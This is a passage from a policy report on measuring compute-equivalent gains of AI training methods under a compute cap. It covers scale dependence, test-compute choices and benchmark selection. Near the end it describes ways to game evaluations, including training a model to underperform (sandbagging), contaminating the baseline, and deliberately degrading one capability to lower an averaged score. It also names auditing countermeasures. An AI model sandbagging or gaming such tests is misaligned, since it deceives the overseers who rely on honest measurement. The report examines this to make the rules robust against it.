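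*Inherited weights* raise a similar problem. A developer can start a large model from the parameters of a smaller one, a technique called model growth. If the smaller model took 3 × 10²³ FLOP and the developer adds 7 × 10²³, the training compute is either 7 × 10²³ or 10²⁴ FLOP, depending on whether the smaller model's compute counts. The choice changes any measured gain by a factor of 1.43, which is more than the gain in the running example.

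*Synthetic data* can take more compute to generate than to train on. For a model of a given size, generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of the compute of training on one. If a 70-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of text to train a 7-billion-parameter model, writing the text takes 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP and training on it takes 4.2 × 10²². It is harder to decide whether to count the larger model's own training. The technique of learning from explanations, listed in the table, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as teachers. GPT-4 alone took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, over 200 times as much as the student. Including all of that in the student's compute would turn a gain of 10 into a large loss, which seems wrong when the teacher already exists and can be used to train any number of students.

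How the calculation treats data will matter a great deal in practice. Patel and Han trained small models with combinations of model recipes and text datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. They didn't test synthetic data, which AI companies use widely.

Increasing *inference* compute, the compute a model uses while answering, is the easiest way to inflate a measured gain. On a set of programming problems, a 300-million-parameter model that made a million attempts at each problem outperformed a 9-billion-parameter model that made a thousand. Davidson and colleagues put the gain at more than 100, since the larger model had taken about 100 times as much compute to train. The smaller model achieved this without any new idea, simply by making more attempts. A CEG used in law would therefore have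 to be measured at a fixed inference budget per task, because otherwise anyone could exceed the threshold by letting a model make more attempts.

For all other compute, a reasonable rule is to count what the next developer would have to spend again. Failed runs would count at the rate they usually occur, and generating synthetic data would count if each new model needed a fresh supply. A one-off search for settings would not count, nor would training a teacher model that already exists. Publishing good settings or a finished synthetic dataset would therefore raise the method's measured gain. This is awkward, but it matches the danger to the cap, which grows once other developers can use the method with little compute.

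The compute cap should cover the same activities as the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), whichever ones the drafters choose. If the cap covered only the final training run while the CEG also included data generation, a developer could move compute into data generation and train a stronger model under the cap with a measured gain of 1.

### When the baseline can never catch up

In the mirror form, the gain may not exist. The baseline in the example can't get below its floor of 1.9 nats with any amount of compute. If a new method reached 1.85 nats, no factor *g* would solve the equation, and one could call the gain either undefined or infinite. The randomness of text limits every method, but a particular baseline may have a floor above that limit. For instance, a network that can only read the last 128 tokens can't use anything earlier in the document.

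Some researchers leave the floor out of the curve, so that any loss above zero corresponds to a finite amount of baseline compute. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) does this. The table below applies curves with and without a floor to the running example. The two curves have the same loss and slope at the reference compute.

| Loss of the new method at *C*₀ | CEG, with a floor of 1.9 | CEG, with no floor |
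|---|---|---|
| 3.37 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 2.65 | 102 | 43 |
| 2.05 | 4.6 million | 2,100 |
| 1.85 | None exists | 9,900 |

The floor makes no difference for a small improvement, but for a very large one the calculated gain depends mostly on the curve, long before it becomes infinite. The true floor is unknown, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that OpenAI's own proposal lists this among its difficulties.

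This is another reason to prefer the saving form. The baseline reaches 3.4 nats at the reference compute, and a better method will reach 3.4 with less compute, so the gain is finite. The gain is undefined only if the new method never matches the baseline, and a regulator can treat that case as no gain.

Neither form works when the baseline can't do the task at all. Davidson and colleagues gave no CEG for many AI agents because a bare language model of any size can't browse the web or run code. They suggested comparing agent designs with each other instead. The same problem can arise with a trivial change, such as a few minutes of training on an answer format. If the test accepts only that format and the baseline never produces it, the baseline scores zero with any amount of compute, so the gain is infinite.

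The opposite fault occurs when extra compute makes the baseline worse on a benchmark. In the second estimate for step-by-step reasoning, the eighth benchmark gave a CEG of 0.05, although the technique raised the larger model's score by more than ten percentage points. Without the technique, the larger model had scored below the smaller one, so the fitted line sloped downward. A regulator could guard against both faults by accepting a CEG only where the baseline's score is above chance and still rising with compute, and by having experts review tasks that the baseline can't do.

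## The compute level at which a gain is measured

A training method can have a compute-equivalent gain below 1 in a small experiment and far above 1 in a large training run, or the other way round. Gains that change with compute are called *scale-dependent*. Some of the most important advances in language modelling have scale-dependent gains, so they would be lawful at one reference compute and restricted at another.

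### Parallel curves and crossing curves

Take an old method whose reducible loss falls as compute to the power −*a*, and a new one whose reducible loss falls as compute to the power −*b*. Both have the same floor, and their curves cross at compute *C*ₓ. To get the gain in the saving form, set the old method's loss at compute *C* equal to the new method's loss at compute *C* / *f*. Solving for *f* gives

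*f*(*C*) = (*C* / *C*ₓ)^(1 − *a*/*b*)

If *b* is larger than *a*, the new method's curve is steeper. Its gain is below 1 before the crossing point and above 1 after it, and it grows without limit as compute increases, as long as both curves keep their shape. If *b* is smaller than *a*, the gain shrinks towards zero instead.

If the two methods' curves have the same slope, they never cross. The new method's reducible loss is a fixed fraction *k* of the old method's, so the gain is *k*^(−1/*a*) at every scale.

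The table shows one invented case of each kind. In the steeper case, *a* = 0.08, *b* = 0.10, and the curves cross at 10²⁰ FLOP. In the parallel case, both exponents are 0.10, and the method's reducible loss is 5% below the baseline's at every compute level.

| Compute of the old-method run (FLOP) | Gain, steeper curve | Gain, parallel curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.40 | 1.67 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.00 | 1.67 |
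| 10²² | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| 10²⁴ | 6.3 | 1.67 |
| 10²⁶ | 16 | 1.67 |

If the threshold is 1.5, a test at 10¹⁸ FLOP would restrict the parallel method and allow the steeper one, even though the steeper one is worth nearly four times as much under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

### From LSTMs to transformers

The most direct evidence that real methods behave like this comes from Gundlach and colleagues. They began with *ablations*, experiments that replace one component of a modern recipe with an older one and measure how much more compute the recipe then needs. Their test model was a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, and the target was a loss of 5.3. Most of the gains were small:

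- a newer activation function, SwiGLU, over its predecessor GeLU: 1.17
- rotary position embeddings, a way of encoding word order, over the original method: 1.44
- the optimiser AdamW over plain gradient descent: 1.67
- any learning-rate schedule over any other: less than 1.05

At roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP, moving from an LSTM to a modern transformer increased compute efficiency by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenisers and mixture-of-experts designs brought the total to about 76. Ho and colleagues (2024) had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, so these changes left most of the estimated progress unexplained.

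Gundlach and colleagues looked for it by training LSTMs and transformers on the same text, at sizes from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. The exponents given earlier, 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, come from these runs, and the two fitted curves cross near 10¹³ FLOP. They also trained a 2017-style transformer, with four components changed back to older versions. Its exponent was 0.089, which they regard as nearly identical to the modern transformer's.

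The second scale-dependent change that Gundlach and colleagues found is a new balance between model size and training text, which involves no new component. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any extra compute to train a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed in their work on the Chinchilla model that developers should increase model size and training text about equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this rebalancing with a formula, without training any models.

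The next table shows the gain at four levels of compute, in the saving form, calculated from the published formula and constants. The gains are approximate because the constants are rounded.

| Compute of the old-method run (FLOP) | LSTM to modern transformer | 2017-style to modern transformer | Kaplan to Chinchilla balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 14 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 10¹⁹ | 49 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 10²² | 340 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
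| 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 2.4 | 18 |

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that frontier compute in 2023 was 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. At that level, they attribute a factor of 352 to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7 to the rebalancing and 2.6 to everything that doesn't depend on scale. These factors multiply to give the total of 3,360 mentioned earlier, so the researchers compare their logarithms. Measured this way, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total.

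The two forms of CEG give very different gains here. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the fitted curves for the LSTM and the modern transformer give a gain of about 360 if that is the LSTM's compute, and about 3,600 if it is the transformer's. A law that named a reference compute without saying which method has to use it would leave a tenfold difference in the gain open to argument.

Nearly all of the LSTM column is extrapolated because the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better tuning might have made LSTMs scale better. Still, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress in every variation they tried.

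The middle column matters most for a legal threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, the four modern components together would be lawful in a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP and restricted in one at 10²⁴, even though the two exponents differ by only 0.004, a difference small enough to ignore in a history of the field.

*Mixture-of-experts* models provide evidence at much larger scales. These networks contain many specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token, so they can have many parameters without using much compute. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models and found that the gain over ordinary, dense networks rises as a power of compute. Their fitted law predicted a gain of more than 7 at 10²² FLOP for one design. They then trained that design and a dense model on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a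 slightly lower loss while using 0.85 billion parameters per token, compared with the dense model's 6.1 billion.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated that mixture-of-experts gives a gain of no more than 2, with the number of experts held constant. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites another study that estimated a gain of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ by a factor of ten, partly because "mixture of experts" covers many designs.

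### Gains that shrink with scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* distinguishes "compute-dependent" innovations, whose main benefits appear at large scale, from "compute-independent" ones, which help at any scale. Its experiments used nanoGPT, a small open-source version of GPT-2, with about 50 million or 110 million parameters. Every run lasted 50,000 steps. The gain was the number of steps the baseline took divided by the number the new method needed to reach the baseline's final loss. (If the new method never got there, the researchers used its own best loss as the target.)

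| Technique | Class | CEG, 50 million parameters | CEG, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The two above plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The researchers emphasise the rise in the first two rows, where methods that were harmful in the small model became nearly neutral in the larger one. However, these gains are inconsistent with the final losses. At the larger size, both attention methods finished with a lower loss than the baseline (3.535 and 3.418 against 3.542), so they must have reached the baseline's loss within the 50,000 steps. By the study's own definition, their gains should be at least 1.

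The other three rows fit the label "compute-independent" poorly. The combined gain of 3.48, the highest in the study, fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Some of that drop may be random variation between runs, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend. But at face value, the gains from layer normalisation and rotary embeddings would each exceed a threshold of 1.5 on the small model and fall below it on the larger one.

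A data filter that improves results at low compute can worsen them at high compute. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, made five filtered versions of a 670-million-token sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The strictest kept 2.1% of the text. They then trained models of up to a billion parameters on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version, repeating the text as often as they liked. The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute and the best with the most compute. Large models could learn something even from poor pages, and filtering left them less text to learn from.

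The compute level at which unfiltered text overtakes filtered text depends on how much text there is. For a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text might overtake one standard filter at around 10³⁰ FLOP, a million times the cap in MIRI's draft. Under that cap, filtering the full archive would still help. But a regulator who tested the filter with many passes over a small sample could find a gain below 1 and wrongly allow the filter. A small-scale test has to shrink the data supply in proportion to the compute, as well as shrinking the model.

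Patel and Han suspect that the gains they measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP would change at larger scales. They think that better data may help large models less because those models have capacity to spare, and that their own runs were too small to show much of the benefit of newer recipes. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

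### How much compute discoveries take

If researchers could discover important methods only through very large experiments, regulators could monitor just those experiments. Barnett (2025) investigated this for MIRI in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and, for each one, added up the compute of all the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

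| Innovation | Total compute of the original experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Rotary position embeddings (2021) | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | 1.05 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design (2024) | 1.19 × 10²³ |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | 3.85 × 10²³ |

Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once, used the most compute of the 36 original projects. None of the projects used as much compute, across all its experiments, as a cap of 10²⁴ would allow for a single run. For 24 of them, the total was below 10²², the level at which MIRI's draft would start to monitor individual runs. Nine of those 24 used a negligible amount, mostly because they rearrange the same calculations to run faster and so needed no full training runs.

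Barnett also considered much stricter limits, on a researcher's total compute rather than on a single model. Capping total operations at GPT-2's training compute, or hardware at eight H100s, would still have allowed about half of the innovations. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The totals leave out failed attempts that nobody published, earlier research behind the innovations, and later work to confirm that the innovations still helped in large models. Barnett also covers only innovations that two open developers adopted, and nothing in post-training. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the totals grew about 2.5-fold a year, and if that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028.

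Of the two changes that dominate Gundlach and colleagues' account, the transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to develop, and on their curves its advantage over the LSTM was already large at that scale. The other, the Chinchilla balance, took over 2,000 times as much. This makes sense, because by their formula it gains nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP. So some scale-dependent methods are easy to recognise in small experiments, but others look useless there.

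### Where to set the reference compute

A university could afford to test for a gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but a test at that scale would have missed the Chinchilla balance between model size and training data. Testing at 10²⁶ FLOP, the compute used for a recent frontier model, would detect more gains, but the law that the test is meant to enforce would prohibit running it.

The natural compromise is to set the reference compute at the cap. Under premise 1, only gains available within the cap matter, so regulators could ignore a method that starts to help only at 10²⁶ FLOP. With the saving form, every run in the comparison would also be legal.

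A gain measured at today's compute may understate a method's importance if the cap might not last. If a treaty collapses, developers will still know about methods whose gains rise steeply with compute. Forethought points out that a method with a gain of 3 today could have a gain of 100 when developers apply it with far more compute. Some plans also raise the cap on purpose. *AI 2040*, which Forethought discusses, would let the largest runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts that this would work, because the advantage of scale-dependent methods becomes more obvious as compute grows. For example, even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's compute levels.

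Whenever regulators change the cap, the reference compute has to change with it, and earlier decisions may no longer hold. Lowering the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP would reduce the Chinchilla balance's gain from 18 to 3.4, and a method with a gain of 1.8 at the old cap could easily fall below a threshold of 1.5.

#### Testing at the cap

The most reliable option is to run the test at full size. On 1,000 H100s at 40% of their peak speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about a month. On the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft allows without monitoring, it would take nearly five years. A regulator could train the baseline once and reuse it for every comparison, but each new method would need its own runs.

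Testing a method with the full capped compute also poses a safety problem. If the method has a gain of 10, the test would produce a model far more capable than any that developers could make before, which is what the rule is supposed to prevent.

Regulators can largely avoid this by training the new method with increasing amounts of compute: 10²², 3 × 10²², 10²³, 3 × 10²³ and 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The last is the cap divided by 1.5, as in the earlier pass-or-fail test. They would stop as soon as a model matched the baseline at the cap, so no test model would be much better than what the baseline already allows. The full series takes about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, little more than a single run at the cap.

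Testing at the cap is a reasonable expense for a national laboratory but not for most inventors. All the experiments in the paper that introduced rotary embeddings together used about a ten-thousandth of the compute of one run at the cap. A rule requiring every researcher to test at this scale would stop most small projects, regardless of their findings.

#### Extrapolating from smaller runs

An approach that uses less compute is to train a *ladder* of models of increasing size, fit a curve to each method's results, and extend both curves to the cap. Runs at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP would together take about a ninth of the compute of one run at 10²⁴. Tian and colleagues' successful prediction shows that this can work for a moderate extrapolation.

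The error grows with the distance between the compute at the top of the ladder, *C*₁, and the compute at the cap, *C*. If a regulator misjudges the difference between the two exponents by *ε*, the estimated gain is wrong by a factor of (*C* / *C*₁)^(*ε*/*b*). An *ε* of 0.005 is realistic, since Gundlach and colleagues cite a study whose exponents for transformers ranged from 0.092 to 0.106. With *b* = 0.093, the estimate would be off by a factor of 1.13 if the ladder stopped one order of magnitude below the cap, 1.28 if it stopped two orders below and 1.86 if it stopped five orders below. An estimate off by a factor of 1.86 would be useless for applying a threshold of 1.5.

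This calculation assumes that the curves are straight on a logarithmic plot. When they aren't, its prediction can be wrong, as the Chinchilla balance shows. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the gain from the balance falls from 1.5 at 10¹⁷ FLOP to 1.0 at 10¹⁹, then rises to 18 at 10²⁴. A regulator who extrapolated from measurements between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP would predict that the change does harm at the cap. Measurements at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP would clearly show the gain rising, from 1.8 to 3.4 to 7.3.

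Gains from post-training may be even harder to predict from small runs. Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, so a model too weak to ever succeed learns little from it. Forethought thinks these gains probably depend on scale but found no work that expresses them as a function of compute. If a technique has no effect below a certain model size, runs below that size show no trend to extrapolate.

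#### Presuming that steep curves are dangerous

The law could instead presume that a method is restricted if its curve is clearly steeper than the baseline's, and let the inventor rebut the presumption with a test at the cap. This would catch methods whose gains are still small but growing, and only disputed cases would need expensive runs.

The further below the cap the ladder ends, the smaller the difference in exponent that the regulator would have to act on. Suppose the new method only equals the baseline at the top of the ladder. For its gain to reach 1.5 at the cap, its exponent must exceed the baseline's by about 0.016 if the cap is one order of magnitude away, 0.008 if it is two and 0.003 if it is five. The exponents of the LSTM and the transformer differ by 0.026, so a ladder that ends near the cap would easily identify a change of that kind. If the ladder ended five orders below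 the cap, the regulator would have to act on a difference smaller than the 0.004 that Gundlach and colleagues treat as negligible, and the presumption would cover much harmless work.

A workable rule would probably combine these approaches. The ladder would end about one order of magnitude below the cap, methods with clearly steeper curves would be presumed restricted, and cases near the threshold would get a full test. Premise 3, that someone can measure the gain using only lawful compute, would then hold for gains at or below the cap, but only for people with access to hundreds of H100s or more. Regulators can only estimate gains above the cap, so the premise does not hold there. A student whose method shows no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't know from that experiment whether the law restricts the method.

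## Choosing the reference benchmark

After a regulator fixes the compute for a comparison, someone still has to test the model that each training run produces. A CEG is a gain on that test, so whoever picks the test largely decides which research the law restricts.

### One innovation, many gains

OpenAI's o1 was the first model trained to reason at length before answering. The gain from reasoning varies widely around the estimate quoted earlier, which equated it to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models and estimated that o1's gain over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, was equivalent to about a ninefold increase in pre-training compute on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions.

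Epoch AI repeated the calculation on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of high-school competition questions, and on another mathematics test, OTIS Mock AIME. Across tests and pairs of models, the gains ranged from 1 to 100. The gain was larger on Mock AIME than on MATH for OpenAI's models, but larger on MATH for Anthropic's. One version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond.

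With a threshold of 1.5, a law would have restricted reasoning training if it used GPQA Diamond, but probably not if it used GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken. Reasoning models barely improved on GeoBench. About 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement.

These gains also include the benefit of longer answers. Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output 10 to 20 times longer, and Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the gain to this extra length. Since gains multiply, a tenfold gain would split into two factors of about 3. Only the factor from training would count under the fixed inference budget proposed earlier, and it would still be twice the threshold.

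### Three kinds of test

A regulator could use loss on held-out text, the score on a single benchmark, or an index that merges many benchmarks into one number.

| | Loss on held-out text | Single benchmark | Merged index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness at small scale | Very smooth | Often noisy, or stuck at chance | Little evidence, since few small models have enough scores |
| Link to the abilities that matter | Loose, and dependent on the text | Close, but only for one skill | Fairly close for general ability, poor for specialists |
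| Saturation | Only near the floor | Often within a few years | Slow, as harder tests join the index |
| Gaming and contamination | Very sensitive to leaked text | Rewards training for the test | Harder to game, but not immune |

### Lower loss without more ability

The main weakness of loss is that it doesn't reliably predict ability. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) where performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores were noisy, had no trend, got worse, or stayed flat and then jumped.

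The text used to measure loss also matters. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared two collections of training text, C4 and RedPajama, on a conversational question-answering task. Which collection seemed to give better performance at a given loss depended on whether they measured loss on web pages or on program code. Companies currently choose this text themselves, as OpenAI did when it measured loss on its own code.

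Loss works better as a benchmark when both methods train on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on earlier evidence that models with the same training data and the same loss have the same capabilities, whatever their size or architecture. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that training data determines how loss on one text translates into loss on another. On this evidence, loss is a reasonable way to judge a new optimiser but a bad way to judge a new dataset. This is a serious limitation because Patel and Han's small models gained more from better data than from better recipes.

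There are exceptions even with fixed data. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained networks with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens. As they added experts, loss kept falling, and so did errors on tests of factual recall and common sense. Results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved at first and then got worse. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra compute when answering removed the effect. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) also found that sparser models did worse than their loss suggested on some reasoning-heavy tasks, although loss predicted performance well on other tasks. The sevenfold gain that Tian and colleagues predicted for a mixture-of-experts design was a gain in loss, so its gain in mathematics could be quite different.

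In a more extreme case, a method could lower loss without improving performance on any task, by getting better only at predicting licence notices, website menus and other boilerplate. On the illustrative baseline used earlier, with an exponent of 0.15, a gain of 1.5 requires loss to fall by about 0.09 nats. If boilerplate makes up a tenth of the text, lowering the loss on boilerplate by 0.9 nats would be enough. A rule based on loss would restrict the method, even though nobody could do anything new with the resulting model.

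Someone who favors loss as the benchmark could reply that some abilities appear suddenly, so a fall in loss may be an early sign of an ability that the regulator's tasks can't detect yet. That is a good reason to check which parts of the text became easier to predict, and perhaps to supervise the work, but a weak reason to ban it.

### Predicting large models from small ones

Task scores are closer to what the law is meant to regulate, but they are often useless in small models. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that did better in small models also did better at 1 billion parameters. It did for about 80% of pairs when the small models had 150 million parameters, where guessing would give 50%. They also tried eight ways of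 extrapolating a curve from several sizes, and none beat this comparison for the same compute.

The results varied widely by task. ARC Easy, a test of simple science questions, gave useful rankings with a hundred-thousandth of the full compute. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gave almost none until the large models themselves were partly trained.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) explains much of this variation with two quantities. *Signal* is how widely a benchmark spreads the scores of different models, and *noise* is how much one model's score fluctuates near the end of training. The ratio of signal to noise correlates strongly with how often small models rank datasets correctly, though neither quantity predicts this well alone.

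One remedy is to measure the probability the model assigns to the text of the correct answer, instead of counting correct answers. The usual unit is *bits per byte*, a form of loss measured only on the answers. The table shows how often 150-million-parameter models ranked pairs of datasets in the same order as billion-parameter models did.

| Benchmark | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
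| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46% | 77% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74% | 96% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89% | 92% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 73% | 73% |
| Average score over 30 tasks | 77% | 84% |

The improvement in mathematics is less impressive than it looks. Heineman and colleagues use the same measure for small and large models, so the 90% means that results from small models predict which large model will assign a higher probability to the correct solutions. Magnusson and colleagues tried to predict which large model would solve more problems, and on mathematics their predictions stayed near chance with either measure. The two studies also use the same suite of models, so they don't independently confirm each other. The largest of those models took about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train, less than a thousandth of a cap of 10²⁴.

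A legal threshold also requires the size of a gain, and a ranking gives only its direction. Heineman and colleagues also predicted actual results for a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion tokens, or about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. On Minerva MATH, the prediction error was 11.9% for the usual score and 1.9% for bits per byte. Using bits per byte reduced the error on 73% of benchmarks but greatly increased it on some others. Even an error of 1.9% may be too large for a legal threshold. On the illustrative baseline, misjudging a loss of 3.4 nats by 1.9% equals misjudging compute by a factor of about 1.3. Part of the error might cancel when a regulator compares two methods, but the regulator should not rely on this near a threshold of 1.5.

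### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known merged index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method behind it, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting all the numbers together lets Epoch AI compare models that never took the same test, and the scale can continue after individual benchmarks saturate. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

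The index correlates fairly well with at least one independent measure of ability. The evaluator METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take humans. The index's scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of this time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, tested whether its conclusions depended on the ECI. Its main findings kept the same direction on two other scales, but its threshold had to change from 12 ECI points to 94.7 on one and 5.0 on the other. A treaty would therefore have to name a specific index, and probably a specific version.

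Converting a difference in ECI into a CEG requires an estimate of how capability scales with compute. In the Llama model families, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that capability rises by an average of 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of compute rises by 1. A CEG of 1.5 is then worth 0.168 × ln 1.5, or about 0.07 units, which is roughly 2 points on the published scale. This rate ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 across Llama families, so the same 2 points could mean a CEG anywhere between 1.4 and 1.8. Scores also shift slightly whenever Epoch AI adds data and refits the index, and a shift that hardly matters in a chart of AI progress could change a legal verdict.

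The ECI is also poorly suited to small test runs. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI said it prioritizes frontier models, so its coverage of smaller ones is "spottier". A regulator could fill that gap by running the tests itself, but it would have to add easier benchmarks on which small models score above chance.

Negotiators could also manipulate the index through their choice of benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight. Negotiators who wanted programming to count for less could ask for three separate reading tests, which would sound harmless.

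### Contamination and gaming

*Contamination* means that a model's training data includes test questions. It can happen by accident, because people post benchmark questions on the web. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured its effect in terms of compute. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. One copy has about 1.4 million tokens, or 0.02% of the largest model's training data.

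A single leaked copy of the test solutions was enough to push almost every model's loss on them below the estimated floor for clean data. In the mirror form of the CEG, one leaked copy therefore counts for more than infinite compute. Accuracy was less sensitive, staying near the clean baseline with 10 copies or fewer and jumping to almost perfect at around 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to essentially zero, which showed that the models had memorised the solutions without learning any mathematics. This is a problem for bits per byte, which makes small experiments more informative but takes fewer leaked copies to distort than accuracy does.

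Developers normally have an incentive to inflate their scores, but under a restriction on research, an inventor who hopes to publish a method would want it to look hardly better than the baseline. Test questions leaked into the new method's data would exaggerate its gain and so count against the inventor, while questions leaked into the baseline's data would hide a real gain. The inventor could also remove helpful text from the test run or train the model to underperform (*sandbagging*). In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project expects auditors to be able to detect sandbagging by training the model further on the tested tasks and searching the company's research records for evidence.

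A merged index makes most of these tricks harder because a developer has to affect many scores at once. Developers can still tune for benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively than others.

### A method that improves only mathematics

Suppose a new way of selecting training text lowers loss on mathematics by 0.5 nats and changes nothing else. If mathematics makes up 2% of the held-out text, overall loss falls by 0.01 nats, and the gain on the illustrative baseline is 1.05. If it makes up 25%, about its share of Nakamura and colleagues' training data, the gain is about 1.8. Whether the method was lawful would then depend only on which text the regulator chose. A mathematics benchmark would probably show a large gain, while a merged index, which measures broad ability, would show a small one.

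Using several benchmarks avoids relying on one arbitrary choice, but the law then needs a rule for combining their results. The table applies three rules to invented gains, with a threshold of 1.5. The first restricts research if the gain on any one benchmark exceeds the threshold. The second uses the geometric mean of the gains, which suits factors that multiply. The third uses a weighted geometric mean focused on dangerous abilities, with 60% of the weight on AI research tasks, 30% on programming, 10% on mathematics and none on reading.

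| Work | Reading | Maths | Programming | AI research | Any | Average | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics text selection | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Restricted | 1.41, allowed | 1.15, allowed |
| Better text for reading | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | Restricted | 1.51, restricted | 1.17, allowed |
| Training on research logs | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.2 | Restricted | 1.27, allowed | 1.74, restricted |
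| New optimiser | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | Allowed | 1.40, allowed | 1.40, allowed |

The "any" rule restricts three of the four and allows the optimiser, the only one that helps substantially with everything. The rule also becomes stricter with each benchmark the regulator adds. The opposite rule, requiring a gain on *every* benchmark, would have allowed reasoning training.

An average depends on details that few legislators would notice. With an arithmetic mean, the mathematics method would have a gain of 1.75 and the law would restrict it. Developers could also lower an average on purpose. A method with a gain of 1.6 on all four tests is restricted, but if its inventor damages the model's reading enough to lower the gain on that test to 0.8, the average falls to 1.35 and the method escapes restriction. It would still escape if the law counted every gain below 1 as 1, because the average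 would only rise to 1.42.

The weighted rule comes closest to the purpose of the law. *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a similar measure, like the ECI but possibly focused on risky capabilities such as automating AI research. Eli and Joel, who worked on risk assessment for SaferAI, go further and recommend studying benchmarks of dangerous capabilities directly instead of relying on CEG and an average task.

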